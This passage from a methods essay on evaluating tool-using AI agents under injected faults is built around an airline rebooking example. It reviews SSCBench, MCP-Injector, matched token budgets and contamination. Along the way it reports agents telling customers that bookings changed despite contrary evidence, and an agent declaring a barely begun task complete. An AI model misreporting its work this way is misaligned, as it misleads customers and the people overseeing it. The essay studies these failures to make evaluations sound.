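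This calculation assumes that both runs respond to the schedule in the same way, as two runs of one agent do. With two different agents, another term remains, the variance across schedules of the gap between their chances of success. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, explain that sharing random numbers makes most sense when the two systems respond similarly to changes in their inputs. Sharing can also increase the variance, as it did in an inventory model reported in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, where it made the responses negatively correlated.

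Redistributed error can have the same effect. Suppose half the schedules contain a timeout and half a stale fare. The new agent succeeds in 90% of runs with timeouts and 50% of runs with stale fares, and the old agent does the reverse. The difference between the agents then has a variance of 0.50 if they share schedules and 0.42 if they use separate ones. The estimate of the average difference is still unbiased, but that average is zero, which hides a 40-point gain and a 40-point loss. Comparing the agents separately for each type of fault removes the extra variance and shows both changes.

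### A worked design: "Luck Is Not Skill"

Sakib's main question is whether shared schedules also help during training. The training method has the agent attempt each task eight times and reinforces those attempts that score above the group's average. If one attempt runs into an outage and another doesn't, the method may reward luck. In one arm, all eight attempts at a task shared a schedule, and in the other, each attempt had its own.

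The agent is Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, working in a simulated back office with thirteen tools for handling customers, orders, stock and support tickets. A program compares the final records with the expected ones, field by field. Separate pools hold 2,000 training tasks, 300 validation tasks and 300 test tasks, and the training and validation tasks involve different customers. Each arm has three training runs of 19,200 attempts, each with its own seed, and runs with matching seeds used the same tasks in the same order.

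Training used five types of fault, at a rate of 25% per eligible call:

- a transient error, where each retry gets a new draw;
- a rate limit, which lasts until the agent has waited long enough;
- an outage, which blocks the same request for the rest of the run;
- a stale read, which can return data from before the latest change;
- a truncated list, which the agent has to fetch in several parts.

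Sakib held out two fault types from training. In a timeout after commit, the system makes the change but reports a timeout, as in the airline's hardest case. In field dropout, a lookup comes back with one field missing. The final tests used 200 new tasks with four schedules each, and every arm faced the same schedules. In an additional challenge test, only the first attempt at each write failed.

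The registered measure of learning was the average success rate on faulted validation tasks over the course of training. To meet the criterion, shared schedules had to lead by at least 0.03 on average and be ahead on every seed. The average lead was 0.037, but the differences on the three seeds were +0.054, −0.002 and +0.059, so the study missed its criterion. The 95% interval, −0.004 to +0.078, also included zero. A companion experiment, in which the grader wrongly failed 10% of correct runs, missed the same criterion with a difference of 0.003.

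On the final test with trained faults, the success rate of the agents trained on shared schedules was 5.1 percentage points higher, with differences of 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points across seeds. This is encouraging, but it can't replace the registered result.

Sharing a schedule among eight attempts means that the agent sees fewer schedules in training, which might make it worse with unfamiliar faults. Sakib therefore registered a non-inferiority test on the held-out faults, with a margin of three points. The agents trained on shared schedules scored 2.3 points higher, and the lower end of the 90% interval was −0.4. They passed because −0.4 is above −3, but the interval includes zero, so the result doesn't establish a gain.

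We need the clean-trained arm to see whether training on faults made the agents more robust at all. Sakib includes it as a descriptive reference, with only two training runs.

| Success on new tasks | Clean-trained | Fault-trained, separate schedules | Fault-trained, shared schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 89.9% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| Trained fault types | 56.4% | 61.8% | 66.8% |
| Held-out fault types | 77.0% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

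Ordinary fault training, with separate schedules, gained 5.4 points on the trained faults and 0.2 on the held-out ones, but lost 3.4 points when no faults occurred. Training with shared schedules did better on all three measures, though most of its gain was also on the trained faults. The gains on held-out faults were smaller partly because those faults did less damage. They lowered the clean-trained agent's score by about 13 points, compared with 33 for the trained faults, so there was less to recover. With so few training runs, differences of two or three points may also be due to chance.

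The study has other weaknesses as a test of robustness, most of which Sakib discloses. The test tasks are new cases of familiar work, built from the same eight templates as the training tasks. Sakib had seen results on the test pool three times before the main study, and one of the six fault-trained runs was a pilot that finished before registration. The results also pool the two held-out faults, even though an agent that retries too eagerly could do worse after a timeout that hides a completed change but no worse when a field is missing. On the challenge test, shared schedules led by 5.4 points during training and passed the registered rule, but the rule was based only on the estimates, and the 95% interval ran from −1.0 to +12.2.

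### Choosing the mix of faults

A study that reports one average over several faults has to decide how often each occurs, and the decision can reverse the result. Suppose the airline's new agent gains 30 points on timeouts and loses 10 on stale fares. If 80% of the faults are timeouts, the average gain is 22 points. If only 20% are, the average is a loss of 2 points.

Sakib set the mix so that luck would account for a substantial share of the variance, after it had accounted for just 3% in a first version of the environment. This mix suits a study of luck, but an airline can't use it to predict which faults its agent will meet.

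Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on real incidents instead. They collected 57,240 discussion threads about bugs and code changes from 1,774 public projects that involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model classified each thread by the kind of failure and how long it lasted. Two researchers independently labelled 117 of these threads and agreed closely with each other. The team used the resulting counts to set how often each of six kinds of fault occurs in MCP-Injector, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Explicit error messages make up 71% of the mix, wrong results with no error message make up 19%, and delays or missing responses make up 10%.

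The experiment had 1,350 runs, one for each combination of two model sizes, three agent frameworks, three conditions, 25 tasks and three seeds. In the first condition, the agent called its tools directly. In the second, its calls passed through MCP-Injector unchanged, and in the third, MCP-Injector added faults. The researchers compared the first two conditions to check whether MCP-Injector itself disturbs the agent, and detected no such effect.

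A language model scored task completion out of 10, and the average fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework, so counting finished runs would have missed most of the damage. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no more of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model, but the interval was wide enough that either could have a modest advantage.

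The mix is also biased by its source, because people rarely file a bug report about a timeout that disappears when they try again. Permanent faults make up 91% of the mix and transient ones less than 1%, and only nine of the 1,905 faults that fired were transient or intermittent. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call it a stress profile and don't claim that it reflects how often tools fail in operation. It would be a poor test of the airline's training on timeouts, because temporary timeouts would hardly ever occur.

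The comparison of frameworks with MCP-Injector shows why it also matters how faults are drawn. MCP-Injector draws faults from a seeded sequence, and each draw depends on the agent's earlier calls, so two frameworks with the same seed can meet different faults. One framework met an average of 8.6 faults per run, while the others met 2.3 and 1.8. The framework that met the most faults also lost more of its score than the most resilient one, but the study can't fully separate the effect of poor error handling from that of greater exposure. Event-based keys would have matched the faults on requests the frameworks shared, but the frameworks could still have made different numbers of calls.

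The airline's developers would do best to take fault frequencies from their own service logs, which record the timeouts that nobody reports. They should also test each type of fault often enough to report a separate result for it. Readers who face a different mix of faults can then reweight the results, and the average won't hide a rare fault that does serious harm.

### Why the study still needs runs without faults

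Training with faults can make an agent worse at ordinary work. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to plan trips under budgets and other constraints. During training, tool calls failed at random with an error message, at rates from 0% to 10%, and the researchers then tested every version without faults. Success changed little at rates up to 5% but dropped clearly at 10%. They attribute the drop to frequent failures leaving too few successful attempts for the agent to learn from. A run of nine calls, about the average in the model's initial training examples, has a 37% chance of at least one failure at a 5% rate and a 61% chance at a 10% rate.

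The experiment includes no test with faults, so it measures only how much this training worsens performance on ordinary tasks. Most studies of robustness measure only how much training improves performance when faults occur. A developer needs both measurements, because an agent that handles outages better but plans ordinary trips worse may leave customers worse off overall.

The robustness ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use, faulted success divided by clean success, can rise merely because clean success falls. For instance, if clean success drops from 80% to 70% while faulted success stays at 56%, the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.80.

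In Sakib's results on held-out faults, the ratio of success with faults to success without them was 0.86 for the clean-trained agents and 0.89 for those trained on faults with separate schedules. Success under those faults differed by only 0.2 points, so the second ratio was higher almost entirely because the clean score was lower. The ratio can also fall when an agent improves in both conditions. If success rises from 80% to 95% without faults and from 56% to 64% with them, the ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.67.

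The two success rates should therefore appear side by side, with the ratio as an extra at most.

One clean run per task may not be enough, because an agent can reach different results on the same task even when no tool fails. Kraishan compares the final state a model leaves after a fault with the one the same model leaves without a fault, and uses the agreement between two fault-free runs as the baseline. If two clean runs end in the same state only 85% of the time, and faulted runs also match clean ones 85% of the time, there is no evidence that the fault did harm.

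## Checking that an injected fault tests what the study claims

If the airline's developers plan 500 runs in which the change tool times out, fewer than 500 will test how the agent handles a timeout. The agent chooses which tools to call, so in some runs it never calls the change tool and the planned timeout never happens. In others, the timeout happens but makes no difference. With some faults, the agent can't discover the problem until it has already misinformed the customer.

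In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on received no fault. In 29 of them the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26 it drew an intermittent fault that never fired. One agent did its unit conversions from memory and scored 9.3 out of 10 for task completion. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports 118 runs out of 2,100 that received no fault, and others in which the fault fired but changed nothing. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) shows the same problem in conventional software, using faults injected into OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. Of 43 runs with faults from a rule-based tool, 22 showed no failure, but in four of those the faulty code had never run.

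An agent can appear robust to an injected fault because the fault never took effect. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced a correct argument in each agent's first tool call with a wrong one, such as Manchester for London. Error rates rose by 25 to 36 percentage points for five of seven models, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, the rate rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%. That model had run no tool in 165 of its 175 injected runs, so there was rarely a tool call to corrupt. An earlier version of the analysis had counted the model as rejecting 95% of the injected errors.

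### Planned, triggered and informative runs

A planned run is one that the researchers scheduled to include a fault, whether or not the fault took effect. *SSCBench* defines a triggered run as one in which the fault took effect and the agent received the faulty response. An informative run is a triggered run that also meets the condition the claim is about. For example, only runs in which an agent saw contradicting evidence can show that it ignores such evidence.

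Each claim therefore has its own denominator.

| Claim about the agent | Runs to divide by |
|---|---|
| It completes more requests when this fault is scheduled | All planned runs |
| It acts on the faulty information or repeats it | Triggered runs |
| It does so despite having seen evidence to the contrary | Triggered runs in which the evidence arrived before the agent first used the information |
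| It corrects itself once it sees the evidence | Runs in which the agent used the faulty information and saw the evidence afterwards |

### SSCBench: did the agent see the evidence in time?

One of the faults in *SSCBench* closely resembles the airline's. A customer asks for a different flight, and the agent calls the tool that updates the reservation. The injection suppresses the update, but the tool still returns "success". In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and looks up the reservation only afterwards. In another, it looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight, and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. The agent makes the same false statement in both runs, but only in the second did it already have evidence against it.

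To separate such runs, the researchers had to define what counts as evidence. An observation is valid counterevidence if it meets five conditions:

- Its source is at least as authoritative as the faulty response.
- It concerns the same reservation or other item.
- It concerns the same state or request, so a lookup made after some later change to the flight doesn't count.
- It rests on data that the injection did not alter to match the fault.
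- Together with what the agent already knows about the task and tools, it is enough to contradict the faulty response.

The last condition is stricter than it sounds. In one retail fault, an order shows the wrong option for an item. The product record lists the valid options, but the agent can't use them to detect the error until it has established which variant the customer ordered.

After the fault is injected, the first use of the affected fact is the first message, tool call or handoff whose content depends on it, whether or not the agent gets the fact right. Looking the fact up does not count as a use. An agent adopts the fault if it treats the false information as true at least once.

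The researchers included a case only after finding a permitted sequence of tool calls that would expose the contradiction before first use. This rules out faults that no agent could have noticed in time, so an agent that never saw that its update had failed could have checked but didn't.

The benchmark has 30 cases of each of four faults: the suppressed update, the wrong item option, a return flight moved to an earlier date, and a changed payment method category. In the last two, the response that contains the fault also contains the data that contradicts it. Five models made 1,191 faulted runs in the same harness, and the fault triggered in 1,189 of them. Three of the models ran each case three times, but the main analysis uses only the first repetition. Programs labelled the events in each run, and human reviewers checked a sample without seeing which model had produced each run.

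For the suppressed update, the models differed greatly in when they saw the unchanged reservation.

| Model | Runs | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the fault in 101 of the 141 runs. They had seen the unchanged reservation before first use in only 17 of those 101, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. The 72% adoption rate is a sound measure of how often the false "success" led agents astray, but a poor measure of how often they disregard evidence. Agents saw the reservation in time in 57 of the 141 runs, and adopted the fault in 17 of those, or 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs but never looked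 at the reservation in time, so its developers would need to get it to check before they could find out what it does with the evidence.

An agent may see the evidence and still not act on it. Agents adopted the earlier return date in all 149 runs, even though it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same response.

The researchers also removed an interface cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation. Across 115 pairs of runs with four of the models, the number of runs with a reread fell from 61 to 18. The number in which the evidence arrived before first use fell from 54 to zero, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. The models and the suppressed update were the same, so a developer who compares two agents should check that both receive identical tool responses, including any hints. Otherwise, the developer could mistake the effect of a line of text in one harness for an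 effect of training.

Another paired check changed the reservation to match the false acknowledgement, so looking it up no longer exposed the error. Agents then adopted the false acknowledgement in all 56 runs, up from 47. The true record had therefore made a difference in nine runs, which confirms that the original fault gave agents a real chance to notice it.

What a "recovery rate" measures also depends on when agents see the evidence. In 27 runs, agents saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the false success, and in 26 of these they no longer endorsed it by the end. In another 17 runs, agents relied on the false success even though they had already seen the record, and in 14 of these they still endorsed it at the end. A measure based on the agent's final position would count most of the first group as recoveries, even though the customer had already received a false message,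 and it would not show whether the agent ever changed the flight. Studies therefore need to count prevented errors, withdrawn errors and repaired damage separately.

### Training changes which runs trigger the fault

If training affects which runs reach the fault, dropping the runs in which the fault never fired means comparing the two arms on different sets of tasks.

Suppose the airline tests a control agent and a fault-trained agent on the same 200 requests, half simple and half complicated. The change tool times out on its first call. The control agent always calls the tool. The fault-trained agent has learned to refer most of the complicated requests to staff instead of calling the tool, and a referral counts as a failure.

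| | Control agent | Fault-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trips that reach the fault | 100, of which 90 succeed | 100, of which 85 succeed |
| Complicated trips that reach the fault | 100, of which 50 succeed | 10, of which 4 succeed |
| Complicated trips referred before the fault | 0 | 90, all failures |
| Success in triggered runs | 140 of 200 (70%) | 89 of 110 (81%) |
| Success in all planned runs | 140 of 200 (70%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |

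The fault-trained agent appears to gain 11 points on triggered runs, but over all planned runs it loses more than 25, and it does worse on both kinds of trip. The gain appears only because the agent stopped attempting the trips on which agents do badly. These are redistributed errors, and dropping the untriggered runs hid them.

Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, which is a variable the treatment can change. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing treated and untreated groups at the same value of such a variable generally has no causal interpretation. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* gives a medical example. Aggressive treatment prevents kidney failure in some patients, so the treated patients who still develop it are the sickest. Among patients with kidney failure, 30% of the treated and 24% of the untreated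 have a heart attack. The treated group was sicker to begin with, so its higher rate doesn't show that the treatment is harmful.

Restricting the comparison to tasks that each agent solved without a fault causes the same problem, because an agent that solves only easy tasks gets an easier test. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, defines "conditional robustness" as the share of tasks solved without a disturbance that an agent still solves under one. It warns that this set of tasks depends on the agent, so readers also need the overall success rate.

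*SSCBench* also ran a faulted case only if the model had first solved the clean task. For the wrong item option, this excluded 54 of the 150 possible first runs and left each model with 18 to 22 of the 30 cases. The researchers repeated the analysis on cases that all the models had solved, and the differences in when evidence arrived remained. They still treat comparisons between runs with early and late evidence as descriptive rather than causal, because the agents determined when the evidence arrived.

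The airline's developers can avoid part of this problem by choosing tasks that the original agent solved before either kind of training. Both trained agents are then tested on the same tasks, and neither agent's results affect which tasks are chosen.

### Reporting all planned runs without losing the explanation

As in Gupta's study of recovery advice, the main comparison should include every planned run. Iannillo and colleagues include the 55 runs that received no fault; dropping them would have raised the measured loss in task completion from 60% to 67%. These runs can't replace a control group, because more than half of them involved no tool call and their tasks scored lower than the others even when no faults were injected.

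Including every run can make a method's effect harder to detect. If a method gains 20 points when a fault fires, and the fault fires in a quarter of the runs, the overall gain may be only 5 points. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, point out that tests of website features often lack statistical power when the analysis includes all users but the feature could affect only a few.

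The overall rate also doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent that never checks the reservation needs a different remedy from one that checks it and ignores what it finds. A gain of zero might mean that training didn't help or that the fault rarely fired. Researchers should therefore divide the runs into subgroups, report how many runs each contains, and state that the agents' own behaviour helped determine which runs fell into each.

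When Gurram injected wrong arguments, the error rate rose by 22.0 percentage points across all 1,085 pairs of runs with and without injection, and by 44.7 points among the 376 pairs in which the injected run executed its calls without errors. The larger figure suggests how much damage a wrong argument does when the call containing it runs. But without injection, agents in that subgroup made errors on only 26% of tasks, compared with 52% overall, so the subgroup is not a typical sample. Gurram labels the 44.7-point figure descriptive.

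Sometimes researchers can put limits on the effect within a subgroup. Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025), in *Post-treatment problems*, start from the fact that the overall effect is a weighted average. If the new agent would reach the fault on a share *p* of the tasks, then

overall effect = *p* × (effect on those tasks) + (1 − *p*) × (effect on the other tasks).

Researchers can estimate the overall effect and *p*, so if they assume an effect on the other tasks, they can calculate the effect on the tasks that reach the fault. In the airline's example, the overall effect is −25.5 points and *p* is 0.55. The other tasks are trips that the new agent referred to staff, and the control agent completes about half of such trips. If the effect on these trips is −50 points, the loss where the fault fires is about 5.5 points. Assuming that training made no difference to them would instead give a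 loss of 46 points. Researchers who can't justify a single assumption can report the results for a plausible range.

Unlike medical trials, agent studies can also have the same agent attempt the same task repeatedly. The developers could use one set of runs to identify the tasks on which the new agent usually reaches the change tool. They would then compare both agents on those tasks in fresh runs, counting every run whether or not the fault fires. Using the same runs for both steps would bring the selection problem back, since agents don't always take the same route. In *SSCBench*, when 89 combinations of model and case were repeated, 11 changed in whether the model saw the evidence early, late or never.

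A more direct solution is to start every agent after the fault has occurred. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) saved 198 states in which an earlier coding agent had declared its work complete although hidden tests still failed. Each new agent received the original request and the flawed work, with no warning. On one of the two sets of tasks, success was 21 to 54 points lower than from a clean start, depending on the agent. The airline's developers could likewise save the state just after a timeout and have both agents continue from it. Every run would then contain the fault, but the comparison would miss anything the agents do before the timeout, including giving up on complicated trips.

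## Equalising training, tokens and attempts

The airline's two agents now face the same tasks and faults, but one may still have more resources. It may have trained for longer, or its harness may let it retry when something goes wrong. Either advantage can raise its success rate under timeouts without making it better at handling them.

### How retries pass for robustness

Suppose an agent completes 40% of faulted tasks. Its developers then add a checker that always recognises a correct result, and let the agent make up to three independent attempts, each on a fresh copy of the airline's database. All three attempts fail with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, so the success rate rises to 78% even though the agent is no more skilled. This new rate is the agent's pass@3, the probability that at least one of three runs succeeds.

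The harness stops at the first success, so a task takes 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 attempts on average. Dividing this by the new success rate gives 2.5 attempts per completed task, the same as for single attempts at 40%.

A real airline has neither a perfect checker nor a fresh database for every attempt. A second attempt inherits whatever the first one did, including any fee it charged. Checkers also make mistakes. If this one accepts every correct result but lets through one wrong result in five, the outcomes are:

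| Outcome | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 40% | 68% |
| Wrong result that passes the checker | 12% | 21% |
| No accepted result | 48% | 11% |

The extra attempts still help, but they also leave more customers with a wrong booking that looks right.

The demand that agent evaluations control for cost goes back to Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*. They compared three elaborate programming agents, which debug their code or reflect on their mistakes, with simple baselines on 164 short problems. One baseline reran the model whenever its code failed the example tests, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. None of the elaborate agents was significantly more accurate. Two cost over 50% more than this baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that even researchers who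 don't care about cost must control for it, because otherwise plain retrying counts as progress.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) found that retries can make a fault look helpful. The agents worked out the value-added tax on 40 synthetic cases, with five runs per case. In one configuration, a control program gives the whole job to one worker agent, checks the form and consistency of the result, and has the worker try again if the checks fail. It was right in 72% of runs without faults and in 88% when the harness forced a timeout (95% interval for the difference, 6.5 to 26.5 points), but with the timeout it used about 2.9 times as many tokens. Santos's explanation is that the timeout triggered roughly two more attempts at the whole job, and the checks filtered out some of the bad ones. Of the five configurations, this one was the least accurate without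 faults and the most accurate under timeouts, so anyone who saw only the faulted runs would have ranked it first for robustness.

### What to match and what to report

| Resource | How a difference can look like robustness | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training attempts and updates | One agent has had more practice | Match both; report training tokens |
| Tuning effort | Developers tried fifty prompts for one arm and two for the other | Allow the same number of candidates and development tasks |
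| Steps or tool calls | One agent has room to recover | Set the same limit; report use |
| Output and input tokens | One agent reasons for longer or has a longer prompt | Set the same limits; report the two separately |
| Wall time | One agent can wait until an outage ends | Set the same limit; report the median |
| Retries | As in the example above | Match them, including the harness's automatic ones |
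| Access to a checker | One agent knows when to try again | Give it to both arms or neither |
| Harness | Prompts, tools or memory suit one agent better | Use the same version |

Models trained on the same questions can still get different amounts of practice. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small model on the same 200 questions. One version imitated 200 expert trajectories, while the other learned by reinforcement, making eight attempts per question in each of ten passes, or about 16,000 attempts. On 100 test questions that needed two linked searches, the reinforcement-trained version solved 81 at least once in 64 attempts, the untrained model 77 and the imitation-trained version 73. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap between the trained versions to the learning signal, since both had seen the same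 questions, but the reinforcement-trained version had also had far more practice at searching.

The clean-trained control raises a similar problem. If both agents make the same number of training attempts, the attempts with faults use more tokens, because recovering from a timeout takes extra calls. The developers can match attempts or tokens but rarely both, so they should match one and report the other.

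Token totals can also mislead, because two agents with equal totals could do very different amounts of new computation. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) reports that 99% of the tokens counted were input, mostly earlier context that the harness sent again on every turn. The server had already processed nearly all of this input, so it computed only 6% of the total tokens afresh.

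*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of harnesses and costs, covering 21,730 runs, nine models and nine benchmarks. Harnesses written for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another, though the general-purpose harness usually cost less. On a web-browsing benchmark, testing GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and testing Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, while their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Both the model and the harness changed, so this comparison can't show which one raised the cost. Claude models generally did better in one of these harnesses and OpenAI's in the other, so even a shared harness can favour one arm of a study, for instance if the airline's developers spent months adjusting theirs to the original agent.

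More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of the leaderboard's 36 comparisons. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising the effort from low to high increased the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 23.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.4 for GPT-5.4. These effects vary too much for anyone to correct for a difference in effort afterwards.

### A matched-token comparison

Santos also checked whether extra tokens could explain why dividing the work appeared to help. Two workers under the control program were right in 83.0% of runs and used 14,590 tokens per case. A single agent with no control program was right in 75.5% and used 11,899. Santos then gave the single agent a longer role description, worked examples and room for notes, until its token use on separate development cases came within 10% of the two workers'. On the test cases, this agent used 13,230 tokens and was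 right in 76.5% of runs.

That leaves a gap of 6.5 points, with an interval from 16.5 points in favour of the two workers to 2.5 in favour of the single agent. Santos had registered a rule that if the difference was not significant and the interval included zero, the paper had to report that any advantage of two workers was consistent with their larger token budget. Santos followed the rule and called the finding inconclusive, although 11% more tokens had gained the single agent only one point, which is some evidence against the token explanation. Without the rule, it would have been easy to present the 6.5 points as a benefit of dividing the work, or the lack of significance as proof that tokens explained the whole gap. Forty cases are too few to support either conclusion, and Santos estimates that a follow-up would need about 90.

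The match was also incomplete because the control program could repeat one step of the job, while the single agent had to redo all of it. Santos included the tokens from these retries in each design's total instead of equalising them. A mistake in the harness initially caused the matched agent to run with its old prompt, so Santos had to repeat those runs. Checking each arm's recorded token use is an easy way to catch this mistake.

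Equalising token use doesn't rule out redistributed error either. When the harness replaced one intermediate record with a plausible but wrong one, the two workers' accuracy fell to 34.5%, while the original single agent's fell only to 56%. Part of this gap comes from timing, because the harness changed the single agent's record only after the agent had finished the rest of its work.

### Equal limits and equal use

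Two agents with the same token limit can use very different amounts of it. Li and colleagues had agents build simulation models of electrical converters from written specifications. Flash-Next, an open model on a small local machine, passed 1 of 48 runs with a limit of 115,000 output tokens. In 26 of those runs, it used up the limit before writing anything and handed in the empty template. With a limit of 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. GPT-6.1 Sol, running in the cloud, passed 12 of 12 under the lower limit and used 12% to 49% of it.

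Flash-Next used 5.4 million output tokens per completed task at the lower limit, compared with 0.4 million at the higher limit, because nearly every run at the lower limit failed.

Runs that reach the limit count as failures under the airline's written claim, but they don't show that the agent is incapable of the task. Li and colleagues caution that a run may hit the limit because of the budget, the way the model works with its tools, or both. When they added a running count of tokens to every tool result, stops at the limit fell from 10 of 24 runs to 2 of 16. Before the change, the harness had cut off four runs that already had a correct model on disk, and afterwards it cut off no such runs. The pass rate rose from 58% to 75%, but the difference was not significant.

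Another check is to let the stopped runs continue. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) did this with runs that had exhausted five million tokens, and only some agents improved substantially. The agent chose to end 39 of the 60 original runs. In one, it delivered 49 answers to a workload of millions and marked the task complete with almost its whole budget left.

Researchers should count runs that stop at the cap separately from silent and honest failures, because those runs end before the agent can report anything. Otherwise, training that makes an agent slower could turn wrong bookings into unfinished ones, and the resulting fall in silent failures would look like an improvement in honesty.

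### Curves of success against budget

A success rate at one limit is a single point on a curve, and two agents' curves can cross. Suppose the airline's fault-trained agent has learned to look up the reservation before and after every change, while the clean-trained agent tends to finish quickly. Their success rates under timeouts might be:

| Limit on tool calls | Clean-trained | Fault-trained |
|---|---|---|
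| 4 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 60% | 58% |
| 10 | 63% | 70% |
| 15 | 63% | 78% |

A study would find a loss of 13 points with a limit of four calls but a gain of 15 points with a limit of fifteen. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found the same pattern in real agents. Reinforcement-trained agents clearly beat their base models when allowed many turns, but their lead shrank under tight turn limits and reversed on some tasks.

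Researchers can plot success against budget without new runs at every limit. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) recorded spending throughout each run of several security agents, then counted a task as solved at a given budget only if the run had succeeded within that budget. On hacking challenges, increasing the budget from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 points and GPT-5.5's by only 2.6.

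This replay assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit. That is reasonable here because the agents had no information about their budgets, but an agent told it has only four calls might skip the second lookup. A replay also cannot show what would have happened beyond the original cap. Fresh runs at two or three limits are a useful check. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the cap for DeepSeek V4 Flash on defensive investigations, its score rose by only 0.9 points (interval −4.9 to +6.9).

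Plots of performance against budget should use the budget the agent was allowed, not the amount it used. *BeyondSWE* (2026) plots coding performance against tokens used and finds that it flattens or declines at the high end. Agents may waste tokens on repeated searches, but hard tasks also take more tokens and fail more often, so such a plot can slope downwards even if a larger budget would help on every task.

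The ranking of tuning methods can change as they use more tokens. In *Escher-Loop*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of improving programs, each with a budget of ten million tokens. On one geometry problem, the hand-designed method reached high scores quickly, but the new method had the best score by the end. In further tests, they reported the average score over the token budget alongside the final score.

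### When the extra steps are the skill

One can object that equal budgets penalise behaviour that a robust agent ought to learn. An agent that looks up the reservation after a timeout uses one more call than an agent that doesn't.

Zhu and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They compared the next actions of a small model before and after reinforcement learning in identical situations. In ordinary situations, the trained version's action was better only 43% to 47% of the time, depending on the task. Right after an error the researchers had inserted, it was better about two thirds of the time. Continuing from those errors, the trained version completed 51.3% of navigation puzzles, compared with 38.6% for the untrained version, and 38.5% of programming tasks, compared with 22.9%. Training had improved recovery from errors, which takes extra turns.

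On the programming tasks, however, the average quality of single steps fell during training while overall success rose, so the agent may have used some of the extra turns to repair its own mistakes. Such mistakes do little harm in a puzzle, but an airline customer who is wrongly charged a fee may not get it back. Varying the turn limit during training improved success across budgets and reduced the decline in step quality.

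The objection is much weaker if the developers ask separately whether the new agent is better at equal cost and whether it is better as deployed. Suppose training raises success from 40% to 70% but makes each run cost three times as much. With three independent attempts and a perfect checker, the old agent would reach 78%, so the new one is not better at equal cost. But the airline has no such checker and can't undo a charge between attempts, so the new agent may well be the better one to deploy.

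In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues similarly distinguish between researchers who want to know which changes improve a model and companies that have to choose a product. To compare the agents at equal cost, the airline's developers should let the control spend the same amount in whatever way helps it most, such as more calls, longer reasoning or safe retries. To compare them as deployed, they should run each agent with its real limits and report the cost per completed request and any harm to customers alongside the success rate. If the new agent wins only the second comparison, they can recommend it to the airline, but they shouldn't claim that it does more with the same resources.

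## Ruling out contamination

A comparison is unfair if one agent already knows the answers, even when the budgets match. Contamination is any exposure of an agent to the test's tasks, answers, faults or grading rules before or during the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists independence from such exposure as one of the conditions for treating a passing score as evidence of capability.

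Exposure can reach the airline's agent by four routes:

- Its training data contained the tasks or their solutions, perhaps because the developers had posted last year's test requests online with the correct bookings.
- It finds the answers during the run, for example in a file of expected reservations that someone left on the test server.
- It knows grading rules that its instructions don't mention. If the grader requires a note on each changed booking, an agent that knows this will pass, and an equally capable agent that doesn't will fail.
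- Training and testing use the same fault template. If every simulated timeout has the same wording and clears on the second call, the agent can learn to recognise the simulation without learning much about timeouts.

### When exposure biases the comparison

A comparison is biased when its arms differ in their exposure to the test material. Suppose the developers build their fault training from a public set of booking requests and later draw test requests from the same set. Only the trained agent has practised on them, so memory raises only its score. If training and testing also share a grader, reinforcement learning can teach the trained agent the grader's hidden rules, even if nobody leaked them. Comparing against the clean-trained agent removes part of this bias, because that agent practises on the same requests with the same grader.

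Contamination can mislead even when both agents have been exposed to the same tasks. If both remember the answers to half the tasks and always pass them, a real gain of 20 points on the other half looks like a gain of 10 overall.

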